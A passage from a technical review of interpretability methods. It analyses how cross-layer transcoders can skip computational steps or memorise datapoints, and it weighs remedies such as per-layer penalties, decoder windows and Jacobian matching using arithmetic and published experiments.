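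The handoff test is also hard to run on a language model. Lange and colleagues ran it only on the Boolean network, where it is easy to remove exactly the right values from the second layer's input. In a language model, $y_1$ contains everything the first layer wrote, and removing all of it would disrupt many other computations. A researcher would have to remove a single feature's contribution, and would need a transcoder or some other method to identify that contribution. For routine use, the team recommends simpler checks. They suggest comparing L0 by layer in a CLT and a PLT trained on the same model, building both graphs for the same prompt, and intervening on the original model to test any intermediate feature that appears only in the PLT's graph.

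## Penalising or limiting writes to distant layers

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) rules out writes to distant layers, but it repeats features and lengthens paths. A compromise would keep cross-layer writes for features that really span several layers, but reduce the training incentive to use them to skip a step. Lange and colleagues suggest several such changes to the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), including penalising each layer's decoder separately, limiting how many layers a feature can reach, and penalising uneven numbers of active features across layers. They had not systematically tested any of these at the time of writing, so most of the case for and against them comes from arithmetic and from experiments run for other reasons.

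### The price of an extra decoder

The standard CLT penalty multiplies a feature's activation by the norm of all its decoders joined into one vector. If the decoders have norms $n_1,\dots,n_N$, that norm is $\sqrt{n_1^2+\dots+n_N^2}$. For $N$ decoders of norm 1 it is $\sqrt N$, so a feature with four decoders gets only twice the penalty of a feature with one, while four separate features with one decoder each would get four times the penalty.

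Weak writes add even less to the penalty. If a feature with one decoder of norm 1 gains a second of norm 0.1, the norm of the concatenated decoders rises from 1 to $\sqrt{1.01}\approx1.005$, an increase of about half a percent. In general, a small extra decoder of norm $\varepsilon$ adds about $\varepsilon^2/2$, so the penalty does very little to discourage a feature from starting to write to a new layer during training.

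The remedy that Lange and colleagues consider most promising is to add up the norms instead, giving $n_1+\dots+n_N$. Then $N$ equal decoders cost $N$, the same as $N$ separate features. But this is only true before the tanh, and it matters a great deal where the sum goes. With activation $a$ and scale $c$, the options are:

$$\underbrace{\tanh\!\Big(c\,a\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k n_k^2}\Big)}_{\text{joined norm}}\qquad \underbrace{\tanh\!\Big(c\,a\textstyle\sum_k n_k\Big)}_{\text{norms summed inside}}\qquad \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_k\tanh(c\,a\,n_k)}_{\text{separate tanh per layer}}$$

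The table gives the penalty, divided by $\lambda$, for a feature with four equal decoders. Strength means $c\times a\times n$ for each decoder. The values are calculated from the formulas, not measured on a trained CLT.

| Strength per decoder | Joined norm | Norms summed inside tanh | Separate tanh per layer | Four separate features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
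| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

At strength 1, the penalty is $\tanh(2)\approx0.96$ with the joined norm and $\tanh(4)\approx0.999$ with the summed norms. Summing raises the one feature's penalty by only 4%, leaving it at about a third of the total for the four features it replaces. The increase is small because the tanh turns the penalty into an approximate count of active features, which doesn't depend on how many layers each feature writes to. Summing the norms makes a substantial difference only for weak activations, where the tanh is nearly linear. With a separate tanh for each layer, the penalty is $4\tanh(1)\approx3.05$ and approximates a count of feature–layer pairs instead.

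Training follows the slope of the penalty, and summing the decoder norms inside the tanh can make that slope smaller than joining them does. At strength 1 (with $c=a=1$), shrinking one of the four decoders reduces the penalty at a rate of about 0.035 per unit of norm when the norms are joined, 0.0013 when they are summed inside the tanh, and 0.42 when each layer has a separate tanh. Summing moves the feature further onto the flat part of the curve, which leaves less pressure to shrink a decoder it doesn't need.

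A separate tanh for each layer therefore looks like the better version of the proposal, though it only removes the joined norm's lower penalty for features that write to several layers. In the Copenhagen example, one feature that writes Denmark at layer 3 and Danish at layer 8 has a penalty of $\tanh(\sqrt2)\approx0.89$ under the joined norm, against $2\tanh(1)\approx1.52$ for two features that take the steps in order. With a separate tanh, both solutions have a penalty of 1.52, so the penalty favours neither the shortcut nor the faithful solution. This may be enough, because shortcuts usually need more features and would again be penalised for them.

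The change also doesn't discourage mixing within a layer. In the earlier two-input example, the single feature that replaced two ReLUs still receives a lower penalty than two separate features would, because both of its outputs are in the same layer.

### An informal trial on Qwen 3

The only public trial of summed norms seems to be one Jakob Hansen described in a comment on Lange and colleagues' online write-up. Hansen had "experimented a little" with the change while training CLTs for the open Qwen 3 models, and saw little difference in the spread of L0 across layers. The decoder norms covered a wider range, which made $c$ harder to set. Hansen suggested that adding a loss term to penalise decoder norms directly might help.

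The arithmetic could explain the lack of change. The comment refers to a coefficient inside the tanh, so Hansen probably summed the norms there too. That would change the penalty by at most a few percent for strongly active features but nearly double it for weakly active ones. We can't tell which case applied without knowing how strong the activations were relative to $c$.

It also suggests why $c$ became harder to set. In a 36-layer model such as Qwen3-8B, a first-layer feature with 36 unit-norm decoders has a joined norm of 6 but a summed norm of 36, while a last-layer feature has a norm of 1 either way. A value of $c$ that suits the last layer makes the penalty on early features saturate almost at once, while one that suits the first layer leaves the penalty on late features close to linear, which shrinks their activations. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that $c$, the penalty weight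 and the learning rate interact in complicated ways, and that wrong settings can leave many features permanently inactive.

The null result is weak evidence because L0 by layer can't distinguish skipping from correct merging. The penalty could have restored some intermediate steps without visibly changing the L0 profile, and Hansen's comment doesn't mention circuits. No one has reported testing a separate tanh per layer on a CLT, and the abstract of Lange and colleagues' conference paper doesn't mention testing any remedy.

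### What separate penalties would cost

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues had already used summed norms, without a tanh, in all their crosscoder experiments. They note that the joined norm gives a better trade-off between squared error and the total number of active features. Summed norms favour a sparse description of each layer, because a feature that writes to ten layers counts roughly ten times. A CLT trained with summed norms should therefore need more active features to reach the same error, although the team gives no figure for the difference.

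Penalising summed decoder norms removes weak shortcuts, but it can also remove weak writes that are genuine. If a feature with activation 1 should contribute an amount $s$ at some later layer and the penalty is linear, the best decoder norm $n$ minimises $(s-n)^2+\lambda n$. This gives $n=s-\lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $s=0.2$, the decoder norm is zero and the contribution ends up in the error term. Under the joined norm with the same values, a feature whose main decoder has norm 1 would keep a second decoder with norm of about 0.16.

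A similar effect occurs in practice when the decoders belong to two models instead of two layers. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version. Each feature had one decoder per model, and the penalty summed their norms. Earlier work had interpreted features with no decoder in the base model as concepts introduced by chat-tuning. Minder and colleagues found that many of the 3,176 such features were artefacts. For some, restoring the missing decoder at up to about half its strength in the chat model would have reduced the error in reconstructing the base model's activations. In other cases, the crosscoder had split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, with identical directions. The penalty does not discourage this split, because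 it adds the same two decoder norms whether they belong to one feature or two.

In a CLT, the equivalent split would turn one feature that spans two layers into two near-duplicates, which is the repetition that cross-layer writes are meant to remove. Nobody has shown that this happens in CLTs, and a tanh would change the details. But a penalty that is equal for one feature and several removes the incentive to merge real duplicates as well as separate steps.

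Minder and colleagues largely avoided both problems with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of inputs and needs no norm penalty. In a CLT, however, TopK methods bring back the original difficulty. An active feature takes up one place in the budget whether it writes to one layer or to 36, so the budget does not penalise extra decoders at all. The version that Zhuo and colleagues favour even rewards them. It ranks features by activation times the norm of their joined decoders, so at equal activation a feature with four unit decoders scores 2 and a feature with one scores 1. Summing the norms instead would raise the first score to 4 and favour far-reaching features even more. To penalise long writes, a TopK budget would have to count the layers that each feature writes to.

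### Decoder windows

A more direct limit is to let each feature write only to its own layer and the next $k$ layers. Lange and colleagues suggest $k=5$ as an example and point out that the limit would also reduce the computing resources needed for training.

The saving is larger in deeper models. A full CLT for $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, because each layer writes to itself and every later layer. For 80 layers, that is 3,240. With a window of $k=5$, each layer writes only to itself and the next five, so the first 75 layers need six matrices each and the last five need $5+4+3+2+1=15$ in total. This gives $450+15=465$ matrices, about a seventh as many. In a 16-layer model, the total falls only from 136 to 81. For a CLT the size of the one Draye and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features per layer, the window would reduce the decoder weights from about 18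 billion to 11 billion.

A program can also save compute without a window by looking up only the decoders of the few hundred features active on a token. Zhuo and colleagues combined this with a better division of the decoder among 128 GPUs and cut the time per training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds. However, the full set of decoders and the optimiser's records for each weight still have to fit in memory, which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck, and a window makes both smaller.

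A window is a weak guarantee of faithfulness. The shortcut in the Boolean toy model needs only a write from the first layer to the second, so every window with $k\ge1$ permits it. Only $k=0$, which is a PLT, rules it out. The Copenhagen shortcut reads at layer 3 and writes Danish five layers later, at layer 8, which is just within the suggested window.

With $k=4$, the layer-3 feature could no longer write to layer 8, but a feature at layer 4 could. That layer-4 feature could compute Danish from either Denmark or Copenhagen, as a PLT feature at layer 8 could. A shorter window makes the feature read from a layer closer to where it writes the result, but doesn't determine what it reads there.

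Lange and colleagues accept that the incentive to skip steps remains inside the window and that a CLT can chain windows together. They offer the window as a pragmatic fix for the most common case, because many of the problematic features they saw wrote across long distances. How much it would help depends on how many layers usually separate a model's successive steps. If most dependent steps are in neighbouring layers, a CLT could still skip them even with a short window.

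If writes are limited to a window of layers, a feature that really persists across many layers would need several copies. A feature that lasts through all the layers of an 80-layer model needs one copy in a full CLT, 14 with a window of $k=5$, and 80 in a PLT. Graphs with a limited window would therefore be larger than a CLT's but probably still manageable.

The best evidence on how windows affect reconstruction again comes from crosscoders. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues varied the window from a single layer to the whole of an 18-layer model and found that the evaluation loss, which combines error and sparsity, changed roughly linearly with window size. No window size gave an especially good trade-off between loss and compute, although they had hoped that short windows would capture most of the benefit of cross-layer features with a fraction of the compute. A windowed crosscoder did about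 as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same compute. This fits the decoder norms, which tended to peak at one layer and often faded gradually, leaving no obvious layer at which to end the window.

Those crosscoders reconstructed the whole residual stream. A CLT reconstructs only what each MLP adds, which should overlap less between layers, so a window might harm reconstruction less. The loss also doesn't measure faithfulness, which is the reason for wanting a window here. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later listed restricted write ranges as an open question for CLTs, along with allowing cross-layer writes only for features in certain layers or for a random subset of features.

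For each feature in two public CLTs, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures the share of the decoder norm that goes to later layers and how closely the encoder resembles one of the original MLP's neurons. At each of four layers in Llama 3.2 1B and four in Gemma 2 2B, features that more closely resembled a neuron tended to write less to later layers. This suggests that a window would mostly affect the features that least resemble the model's own neurons. Some of these may be shortcuts. Others may be concepts that several layers compute jointly, which would not resemble any single neuron either, and the correlation can't distinguish between the two.

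### Penalising uneven activity across layers

Lange and colleagues also suggest adding a loss term that discourages extreme differences in L0 between layers, like those in their CLT for GPT-2 small. They caution that some layers may do very little on a given input, and that a CLT trained to keep L0 similar across layers would have to learn spurious features for them.

Uneven L0 is also the simplest warning sign that a CLT may be skipping steps, and training against it can remove the sign without fixing the fault. A CLT could satisfy the new term by activating late-layer features that write almost nothing, while its early features still supplied the results.

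Zhuo and colleagues compared CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base to find a better way of controlling sparsity, but their comparison also gives an estimate of how much a CLT loses when every layer must have the same number of active features. Two of their versions have 32,768 features per layer, the same training settings and a limit of 360 active features per token. Per-Layer TopK gives each of the 36 layers exactly ten. Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the top 360 regardless of layer.

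| | Per-Layer TopK | Cross-Layer TopK |
|---|---|---|
| FVU (unexplained variance) | 27.64% | 27.07% |
| Replacement score | 0.577 | 0.617 |
| Completeness score | 0.894 | 0.902 |
| Active features, layer 16 | 10 | 14.36 |
| Active features, layer 36 | 10 | 0.90 |

The fixed budget makes reconstruction slightly worse. Zhuo and colleagues also found that FVU is proportional to the budget raised to the power −0.13. If this holds for Per-Layer TopK, it would need about 17% more active features, or roughly 420 per token, to match the other version's FVU. A softer penalty on unevenness would presumably harm reconstruction less than a fixed budget does.

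Much of the unevenness in Cross-Layer TopK's L0 arises because middle layers are harder to reconstruct. With ten features each, layers 15 to 19 have an FVU above 40%, compared with 5% to 12% in the first few layers. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of features that Cross-Layer TopK assigns to a layer correlates at 0.85 with that layer's FVU under the fixed budget. A penalty on uneven L0 would discourage this sensible allocation.

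The feature counts at the two ends of the network look more suspicious. Layer 3 gets 13.8 active features despite being easy to reconstruct, and the last layers get very few even though several of them are not especially easy. Zhuo and colleagues connect this to Lange and colleagues' argument that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. Cross-Layer TopK also reconstructs the last nine layers worse than Per-Layer TopK, by up to 2.2 percentage points, while doing better in the other 27. So Per-Layer TopK's fixed budget does bring back useful late-layer features, but these don't necessarily restore the missing steps. Early features in Per-Layer TopK can still write to every later layer, and the late ones may only correct what the early ones get wrong.

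The higher replacement score of Cross-Layer TopK does not settle which version is more faithful, because part of the gain may come from shorter paths, as in the earlier comparison of CLTs and PLTs. If the replacement score is again roughly the completeness score raised to the power of the average path length, paths average about 4.9 steps for Per-Layer TopK and 4.7 for Cross-Layer TopK. At an unchanged 4.9 steps, better completeness alone would have raised the score from 0.577 to about 0.60, and shorter paths would account for the rest of the gain to 0.617. This is a rough calculation from averages over 100 prompts, and Zhuo and colleagues did not report path lengths. If the paths did get shorter, Cross-Layer TopK could have correctly merged duplicates or lost real steps. Distinguishing these would require interventions on Qwen itself, but the study measured only reconstruction and the completeness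 of the graphs.

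## Matching the Jacobian of the original layer

Limiting or penalising long writes does nothing to prevent datapoint features, which memorise a frequent input within a single layer. To address this, Olah proposes training a transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian as well as its output. In the earlier two-input example, the two layers have the same outputs but different Jacobians.

### Why derivatives describe mechanism

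The Jacobian of an MLP with ReLU neurons has the same form as a ReLU transcoder's. Close to a given input, inactive neurons contribute nothing and active ones respond linearly. If neuron $i$ has input weights $w_i$ and output weights $u_i$, the Jacobian is therefore a sum over the active neurons:

$$J(x)=\sum_{i\,\text{active}} u_i w_i^{\top}$$

Comparing the weights directly is simpler but unreliable, because many sets of weights describe the same layer. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the layer's output, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. Both changes leave the outer products $u_i w_i^{\top}$ the same, so Olah treats the Jacobian as a natural standard form of the parameters. The Jacobian's size also doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, so researchers can compare a layer of 10,000 neurons with a transcoder of 200,000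 features.

The Jacobian at one input gives only the sum of the active neurons' contributions, but we can tell the neurons apart by how the Jacobian changes across inputs. When an input crosses the point where neuron $i$ switches on, the Jacobian jumps by $u_i w_i^{\top}$. A ReLU transcoder that matched the original Jacobian on every possible input would need the same jumps in the same places and so, apart from degenerate cases, the same neurons.

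Training can compare the Jacobians only at inputs in the dataset, so it imposes a much weaker condition than matching them at every input. This condition is still far more demanding than matching outputs. For one token in Gemma 3 4B, the MLP output has 2,560 entries, while the Jacobian has about 6.6 million.

### The penalty and its estimate

The matching penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices, multiplied by a weight $\mu$:

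$$\mu\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

Computing both matrices in full for every token would be extremely expensive. Olah instead draws a random vector $v$ and compares $J_{\text{MLP}}v$ with $J_{\text{transcoder}}v$, the responses of the two layers to a small step in the direction $v$. Write $A$ for the difference between the Jacobians. The expected square of entry $i$ of $Av$ is

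$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}v_j\Big)^2=\sum_{j,k}A_{ij}A_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[v_jv_k]=\sum_j A_{ij}^2$$

The last step requires $v$ to have identity covariance, meaning that the square of each entry averages 1 and the product of two different entries averages 0. Independent entries of $+1$ or $-1$ satisfy this. Summing over $i$ gives $\mathbb{E}\|Av\|^2=\|A\|_F^2$, so the estimate is right on average. Random unit vectors also work if we multiply the result by the input dimension.

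In the two-input example, the original Jacobian is the identity and the replacement's Jacobian has $\tfrac12$ in every entry. Their difference has entries of $\pm\tfrac12$ and a squared norm of 1. The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ give an estimate of 0, because the two layers respond identically when both inputs change by the same amount. The vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ give 2. The average over all four vectors is 1, which matches the squared norm, but an estimate from a single vector can be 0 even though the Jacobians differ. Training averages over thousands of tokens per step, which should remove most of this noise.

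The estimate takes fairly little compute for a transcoder. $J_{\text{transcoder}}v$ is the sum of the active features' decoder vectors, each weighted by the dot product of that feature's encoder vector with $v$. The original MLP needs a similar extra calculation, and training must then backpropagate through the comparison. Each random vector should therefore take roughly as much compute as one more pass through both layers, though nobody seems to have published timings. Researchers who normally train on stored inputs and outputs would also have to keep the original MLP's weights loaded, because stored outputs contain no derivatives.

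An even simpler method is to add noise to the inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, worked with a teacher network $T$ and a student $S$ trained to copy it. If both receive the same input plus random noise $\xi$ of scale $\sigma$, the expected squared error is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|T(x+\xi)-S(x+\xi)\|^2\approx\|T(x)-S(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\|J_T(x)-J_S(x)\|_F^2$$

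The first term is the ordinary output error and the second is the matching penalty. For ReLU layers, this is exact as long as the noise is too small to switch any unit on or off. Training a transcoder on slightly noisy inputs, with the original layer's outputs on those same inputs as targets, would therefore match the Jacobian without computing any derivatives of the original layer.

### The absolute-value model

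Olah's toy layer takes the absolute value of each input coordinate. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each coordinate of the training data is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. On this data, a transcoder with a tanh sparsity penalty readily finds the true neurons. With a plain penalty on the sum of activations, the transcoder tends to fill spare capacity with duplicates.

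Olah then replaces a fixed fraction of the data with one repeated point $p$, which is 1 on the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The original layer doesn't treat $p$ specially, but the transcoder learns a datapoint feature for it. If $s$ is the scale of the feature's encoder, it adds

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x-b)$$

to the output. With $s=1$ and $b=2$, the feature has an activation of $3-2=1$ on $p$ and writes $p$, which is the correct answer.

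Olah measures memorisation by how much better a feature's output on $p$ matches $p$ as a whole than it matches any one of the three coordinates. Projecting this feature's output onto the direction of $p$ gives $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, and its largest single coordinate is 1, so it scores 0.73. For a faithful feature that writes only the first coordinate, the projection is 0.58 and the largest coordinate is 1, and the measure sets the negative difference to zero. He calls the measure crude but a useful start.

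He varied the fraction of repeated data and the sparsity weight together, and found that their product controls whether datapoint features form. The sparsity penalty explains why. On $p$, three faithful features have a penalty of $3\lambda\tanh(1)\approx2.28\lambda$ (with $c=1$), while the datapoint feature has one of $\lambda\tanh(\sqrt3)\approx0.94\lambda$. Memorising therefore lowers the penalty by about $1.35\lambda$ each time $p$ occurs, or by $1.35\lambda r$ on average if $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data. This reduction has to outweigh the errors the datapoint feature causes on nearby inputs, which depend on neither $\lambda$ nor $r$ when $r$ is small.

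At 5% repetition, where memorising is only just worthwhile, the transcoder also keeps a feature for each of the three coordinates, but rotates them so they are inactive on $p$. For example, the encoder $(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ gives 1 when only the first coordinate is present and 0 on $p$. One repeated point can therefore distort features that are otherwise correct.

On the three repeated coordinates, the true Jacobian at $p$ is the identity, because each output depends only on its own input. The datapoint feature with $s=1$ instead gives a matrix of all ones, so each output depends equally on all three inputs. The six off-diagonal entries are each wrong by 1, for a total squared error of 6.

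Other choices of $s$ and $b$ also reproduce $p$ perfectly, provided that $3s-b=1$. A feature with a larger $s$ responds to a narrower range of inputs but has a larger Jacobian error:

| Encoder scale $s$ | $b$ | Active when $x_1+x_2+x_3$ exceeds | Squared Jacobian error at $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 27 |

No single feature can have an error below 2, because its Jacobian is one outer product, which can match the identity along at most one direction and leaves an error of 1 along each of the other two. Reaching 2 requires giving up selectivity. With $s=\tfrac13$, the feature is active whenever the three coordinates have a positive sum, and it spoils the output on a large share of the data.

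With a matching weight of $\mu$, the feature with $s=1$ adds $6\mu$ to the loss on $p$ and subtracts $1.35\lambda$ from it. The penalty should therefore remove the feature once $\mu$ exceeds about $0.22\lambda$. The frequency of $p$ does not affect this threshold, because both terms apply only when $p$ occurs.

In Olah's experiment, adding the penalty greatly improved the memorisation score and eliminated the datapoint feature, but the three coordinate features remained slightly rotated. Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary, like a few minutes of results at a lab meeting.

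He doesn't explain the rotation, but it may arise because the Jacobian at $p$ constrains only the sum of the features' contributions. Suppose three features use perpendicular unit vectors $r_1,r_2,r_3$ as both encoders and decoders. If all three are active on $p$, they reproduce it exactly, and their Jacobian $\sum_i r_ir_i^{\top}$ is the identity however the vectors are rotated. Rotating them can lower the sparsity penalty, though. Without rotation, the activations are 1, 1 and 1, and the penalty is $2.28\lambda$. One possible rotation gives activations of 1.6, 0.5 and 0.44, and a penalty of $1.80\lambda$. For inputs with only one nonzero coordinate, the penalty instead favours no rotation, since a rotated set would need several features to represent them. A slight rotation is a plausible compromise between the two kinds of input.

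### Faking the gradient

A transcoder can also match the Jacobian without changing how it computes most of its output. It can do this by creating features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the output or the sparsity penalty, but they contribute fully to the Jacobian. Olah compares this to gradient masking in research on adversarial attacks, where networks learn to manipulate their own gradients.

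Three extra features can disguise the datapoint feature. The first has an encoder of 100 on the first coordinate, a bias of −99.99 and a decoder of $(0,-0.01,-0.01)$. On $p$ its activation is 0.01 and it changes the output by only 0.0001, but its contribution to the Jacobian cancels two of the unwanted off-diagonal 1s. Two similar features for the other coordinates cancel the remaining four. The Jacobian at $p$ is now exactly the identity, although almost all of the output still comes from memorisation. The sparsity penalty is about $0.94\lambda$, still far below the faithful solution's $2.28\lambda$.

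Counting the features active on $p$ would distinguish the two versions, because the disguised one has four and the faithful one has three. A tanh penalty is closer to such a count than a plain sum of activations is, and Olah found that it helps significantly. But it gives little protection in this extreme case, because tanh is almost linear near zero. Features with such narrow ranges may be hard to find in training, though.

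Olah also suggests, but does not test, a counter-penalty on the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian. For an active feature, this size is the encoder's norm times the decoder's norm, which is easy to compute. In the example, the three faithful features total 3, while the disguised version totals about 7.2. The original datapoint feature also scores 3 on its own, so the counter-penalty can only supplement Jacobian matching. It also doesn't discourage the rotation described above, which leaves the total at 3.

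A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may be able to fake gradients more easily. In the Boolean circuit, the second layer's neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. When the answer is true, its output has a derivative of 1 with respect to each of the four intermediate values. The unfaithful CLT had no active second-layer features, so its derivatives there are all zero and the squared error is 4. Applied layer by layer, the matching loss would penalize the skipped step.

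But the CLT could then learn the right second-layer feature with a bias of −1.99 instead of −1. On true inputs this feature has the correct derivatives but an activation of 0.01, and the early features can keep supplying the other 99% of the answer. This requires no large weights, so the counter-penalty is the same for the fake feature as for the real one. Removing $e$ would make $i$ fall from 1 to 0 in the original network, but only from 1 to 0.99 in this CLT. Nobody has reported a CLT learning this, but the example shows that a matching Jacobian guarantees the right response only to small changes, and researchers who test circuits usually make large ones.

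### Thresholds that derivatives do not register

Most open transcoders use JumpReLU. When a feature crosses its learned threshold, its activation jumps, but its derivative is simply 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, like an ordinary ReLU's on either side of zero. The Jacobian at a training input therefore doesn't depend on how close a feature is to switching off.

This weakens the penalty on datapoint features. With ReLU, a feature for $p$ could reach the minimum Jacobian error of 2 only by responding to a wide range of inputs. A JumpReLU feature with an encoder of $p/3$, no bias and a threshold of 0.9 has an activation of 1 on $p$ and the same error of 2, but it is active only when the three coordinates average more than 0.9. The matching weight needed to remove this feature rises to about $0.67\lambda$, three times the weight needed for the ReLU feature with $s=1$.

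Ordinary gradients also provide no information about how to move a threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski, like others who train JumpReLU transcoders, use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope in a window around the jump. A Jacobian penalty would need a similar device to influence thresholds directly. Training on noisy inputs would avoid part of the problem, because the noise would sometimes push a feature below its threshold and sharply increase the output error. But when the noise is large enough to do this, the method is no longer equivalent to matching derivatives.

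### How closely a sparse layer can match

Each active feature contributes one outer product to the transcoder's Jacobian, so the rank of that matrix can't exceed the number of active features. One of Google's open transcoders for Gemma 3 4B has about 47 active features per token. Its Jacobian can respond along at most 47 independent directions out of 2,560, however long it trains. (Replacement layers whose features each contain a whole linear map can exceed this cap.)

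The best possible match under such a cap depends on the original Jacobian's singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which measure how strongly the layer responds along its successive principal directions. The closest matrix of rank $k$ keeps the $k$ largest, and its cosine similarity with the original is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}}$$

With a rank of 47, the similarity could be at most 0.14 if all 2,560 singular values were equal, but close to 1 if a few were much larger than the rest.

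Shabalin and Piotrowski measured Jacobian alignment and this ceiling for six open transcoders on three sizes of Gemma 3, using 64 passages of web text. At layer 22 of the 4B model, the transcoder's total alignment was about 0.3, nearly all of it from features that closely match single neurons. Even after the best rescaling, a similarity of 0.3 leaves $1-0.3^2=91\%$ of the squared Jacobian unmatched, far more than one would guess from reconstruction errors.

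In the comparison mentioned earlier, the team pruned the original MLP to its most active neurons. On each token, they kept as many neurons as the transcoder had active features. Gemma's neurons multiply two signals instead of applying a ReLU, but each still contributes one outer product to the Jacobian, so the comparison is at equal rank. In late layers of all six cases, the pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder. The low-rank ceiling was higher still, though the team judged that the pruned neurons already get most of the way to it.

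In late layers, a matching penalty can improve alignment only to a limited extent unless the transcoder uses more active features. Raising alignment from 0.3 to 0.5 would still leave 75% of the squared Jacobian unmatched, but it could be valuable if the matched part contains the dependences researchers want to trace.

Alignment scores also depend on where they are measured. At many layers of Gemma 3, fewer than ten neurons or features point along the weights of the normalisation step after the MLP. They would dominate the cosine similarity if it included that step, so the team measured alignment before it. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so in the toy model the datapoint feature's all-ones matrix has the highest alignment with the identity that any single feature can reach (0.58), even though its squared error is three times the minimum for a single feature.

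### Whether a perfect match is desirable

Olah argues that a transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly, because part of the Jacobian is a side effect of superposition, where the model squeezes many features into few neurons. If one feature is active and the model spreads it over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other things, he would expect one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the other things. A readable replacement should leave out the small ones.

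On this view the rank cap may do little harm, since a capped transcoder would fit the large singular values first. But a small singular value could also come from a real computation with a weak effect on this input, and we can't distinguish that from blur using the Jacobian alone. If the ceiling for Gemma 3 is as close to the pruned neurons as Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest, much of the squared Jacobian lies in the tail of small singular values, so it matters which explanation is right. They offer some evidence that the tail has little effect on behaviour. After they trained a linear correction to the pruned neurons' output, the replacement model predicted the original's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did.

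A possible compromise is to match the Jacobian only along directions that matter. If the random vectors have covariance $C$ instead of the identity, the expected penalty becomes $\mathrm{tr}(ACA^{\top})$, which gives more weight to errors along directions that $v$ often takes. Researchers could draw $v$ from the decoders of earlier features, which are the directions they later perturb when testing a circuit. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) provides a theoretical precedent by studying two-layer ReLU networks trained on outputs and a chosen set of directional derivatives.

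Apparently no one has published a trial of Jacobian matching on a transcoder for a language model, with either random or chosen vectors. Olah mentioned in August 2025 that colleagues were working on how these ideas relate to real models, but left that work out of the note. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review from July 2026, still calls the method a proposed solution. It also claims that the penalty forces a transcoder to learn a procedure more similar to the original layer's, which is too strong given the rank cap and the ways of faking a match.

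### What knowledge distillation suggests

The closest experimental evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which researchers train a student network to copy a teacher. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) trained the student to match the teacher's derivatives as well as its outputs, and reported that this produced better copies of a trained decision-making policy. The paper argues that derivatives help by adding information to each training example, not by pushing the student towards simpler functions. Srinivas and Fleuret found that Jacobian penalties improved distillation and robustness to noise on standard image datasets. They used only the derivatives of the correct class's output, to avoid computing the full Jacobian.

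A better copy need not use the same mechanism. Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, tested this more directly. They define a mechanism by the aspects of the data that a model relies on. For example, if a classifier's answer stays the same when the background of a photo changes, it isn't using the background. This definition is behavioural, so two networks could share a mechanism in this sense and still use different internal steps.

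In their image task, three cues can indicate the correct class: a photo, a picture of clothing joined to it, and the position of a box of random pixels. The team trained teachers and students on every combination of these cues, making 49 teacher-student pairs, and tested each student on images that contained only some of the cues. With ordinary distillation, students tended to learn the box and ignore the harder cues when the box was in both the teacher's and the student's training data.

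Jacobian matching made students somewhat more likely to acquire cues that only the teacher's data contained, and less likely to pick up new cues from their own data. Both effects are in the desired direction, but Wu and colleagues call them subtle and the transfer imperfect. Students' outputs moved closer to the teacher's when both had trained on the same combination of cues, and further away when the combinations differed. This dependence on training data may matter for transcoders, because outside researchers rarely have the data that a language model was trained on.

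The effect was clearer in a task with strings of bits. The label depended on whether the number of ones in a selected part of the string was odd or even, and a simpler parity elsewhere in the string agreed with the label in a chosen share of the examples. The teacher had learned only the harder rule. Matching its Jacobian at the training inputs helped students learn that rule in fewer steps, but they never learned it when the simpler parity agreed with the label in every example, which left the data unable to separate the two rules.

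Wu and colleagues warn against generalising from these results and also report slower training on the images. Transcoders may benefit more from Jacobian matching than Wu's student networks did, because a transcoder replaces only one layer while the students were whole networks. However, the transcoder's sparsity penalty is a reason to expect less benefit.

### Sparse Jacobians are a different goal

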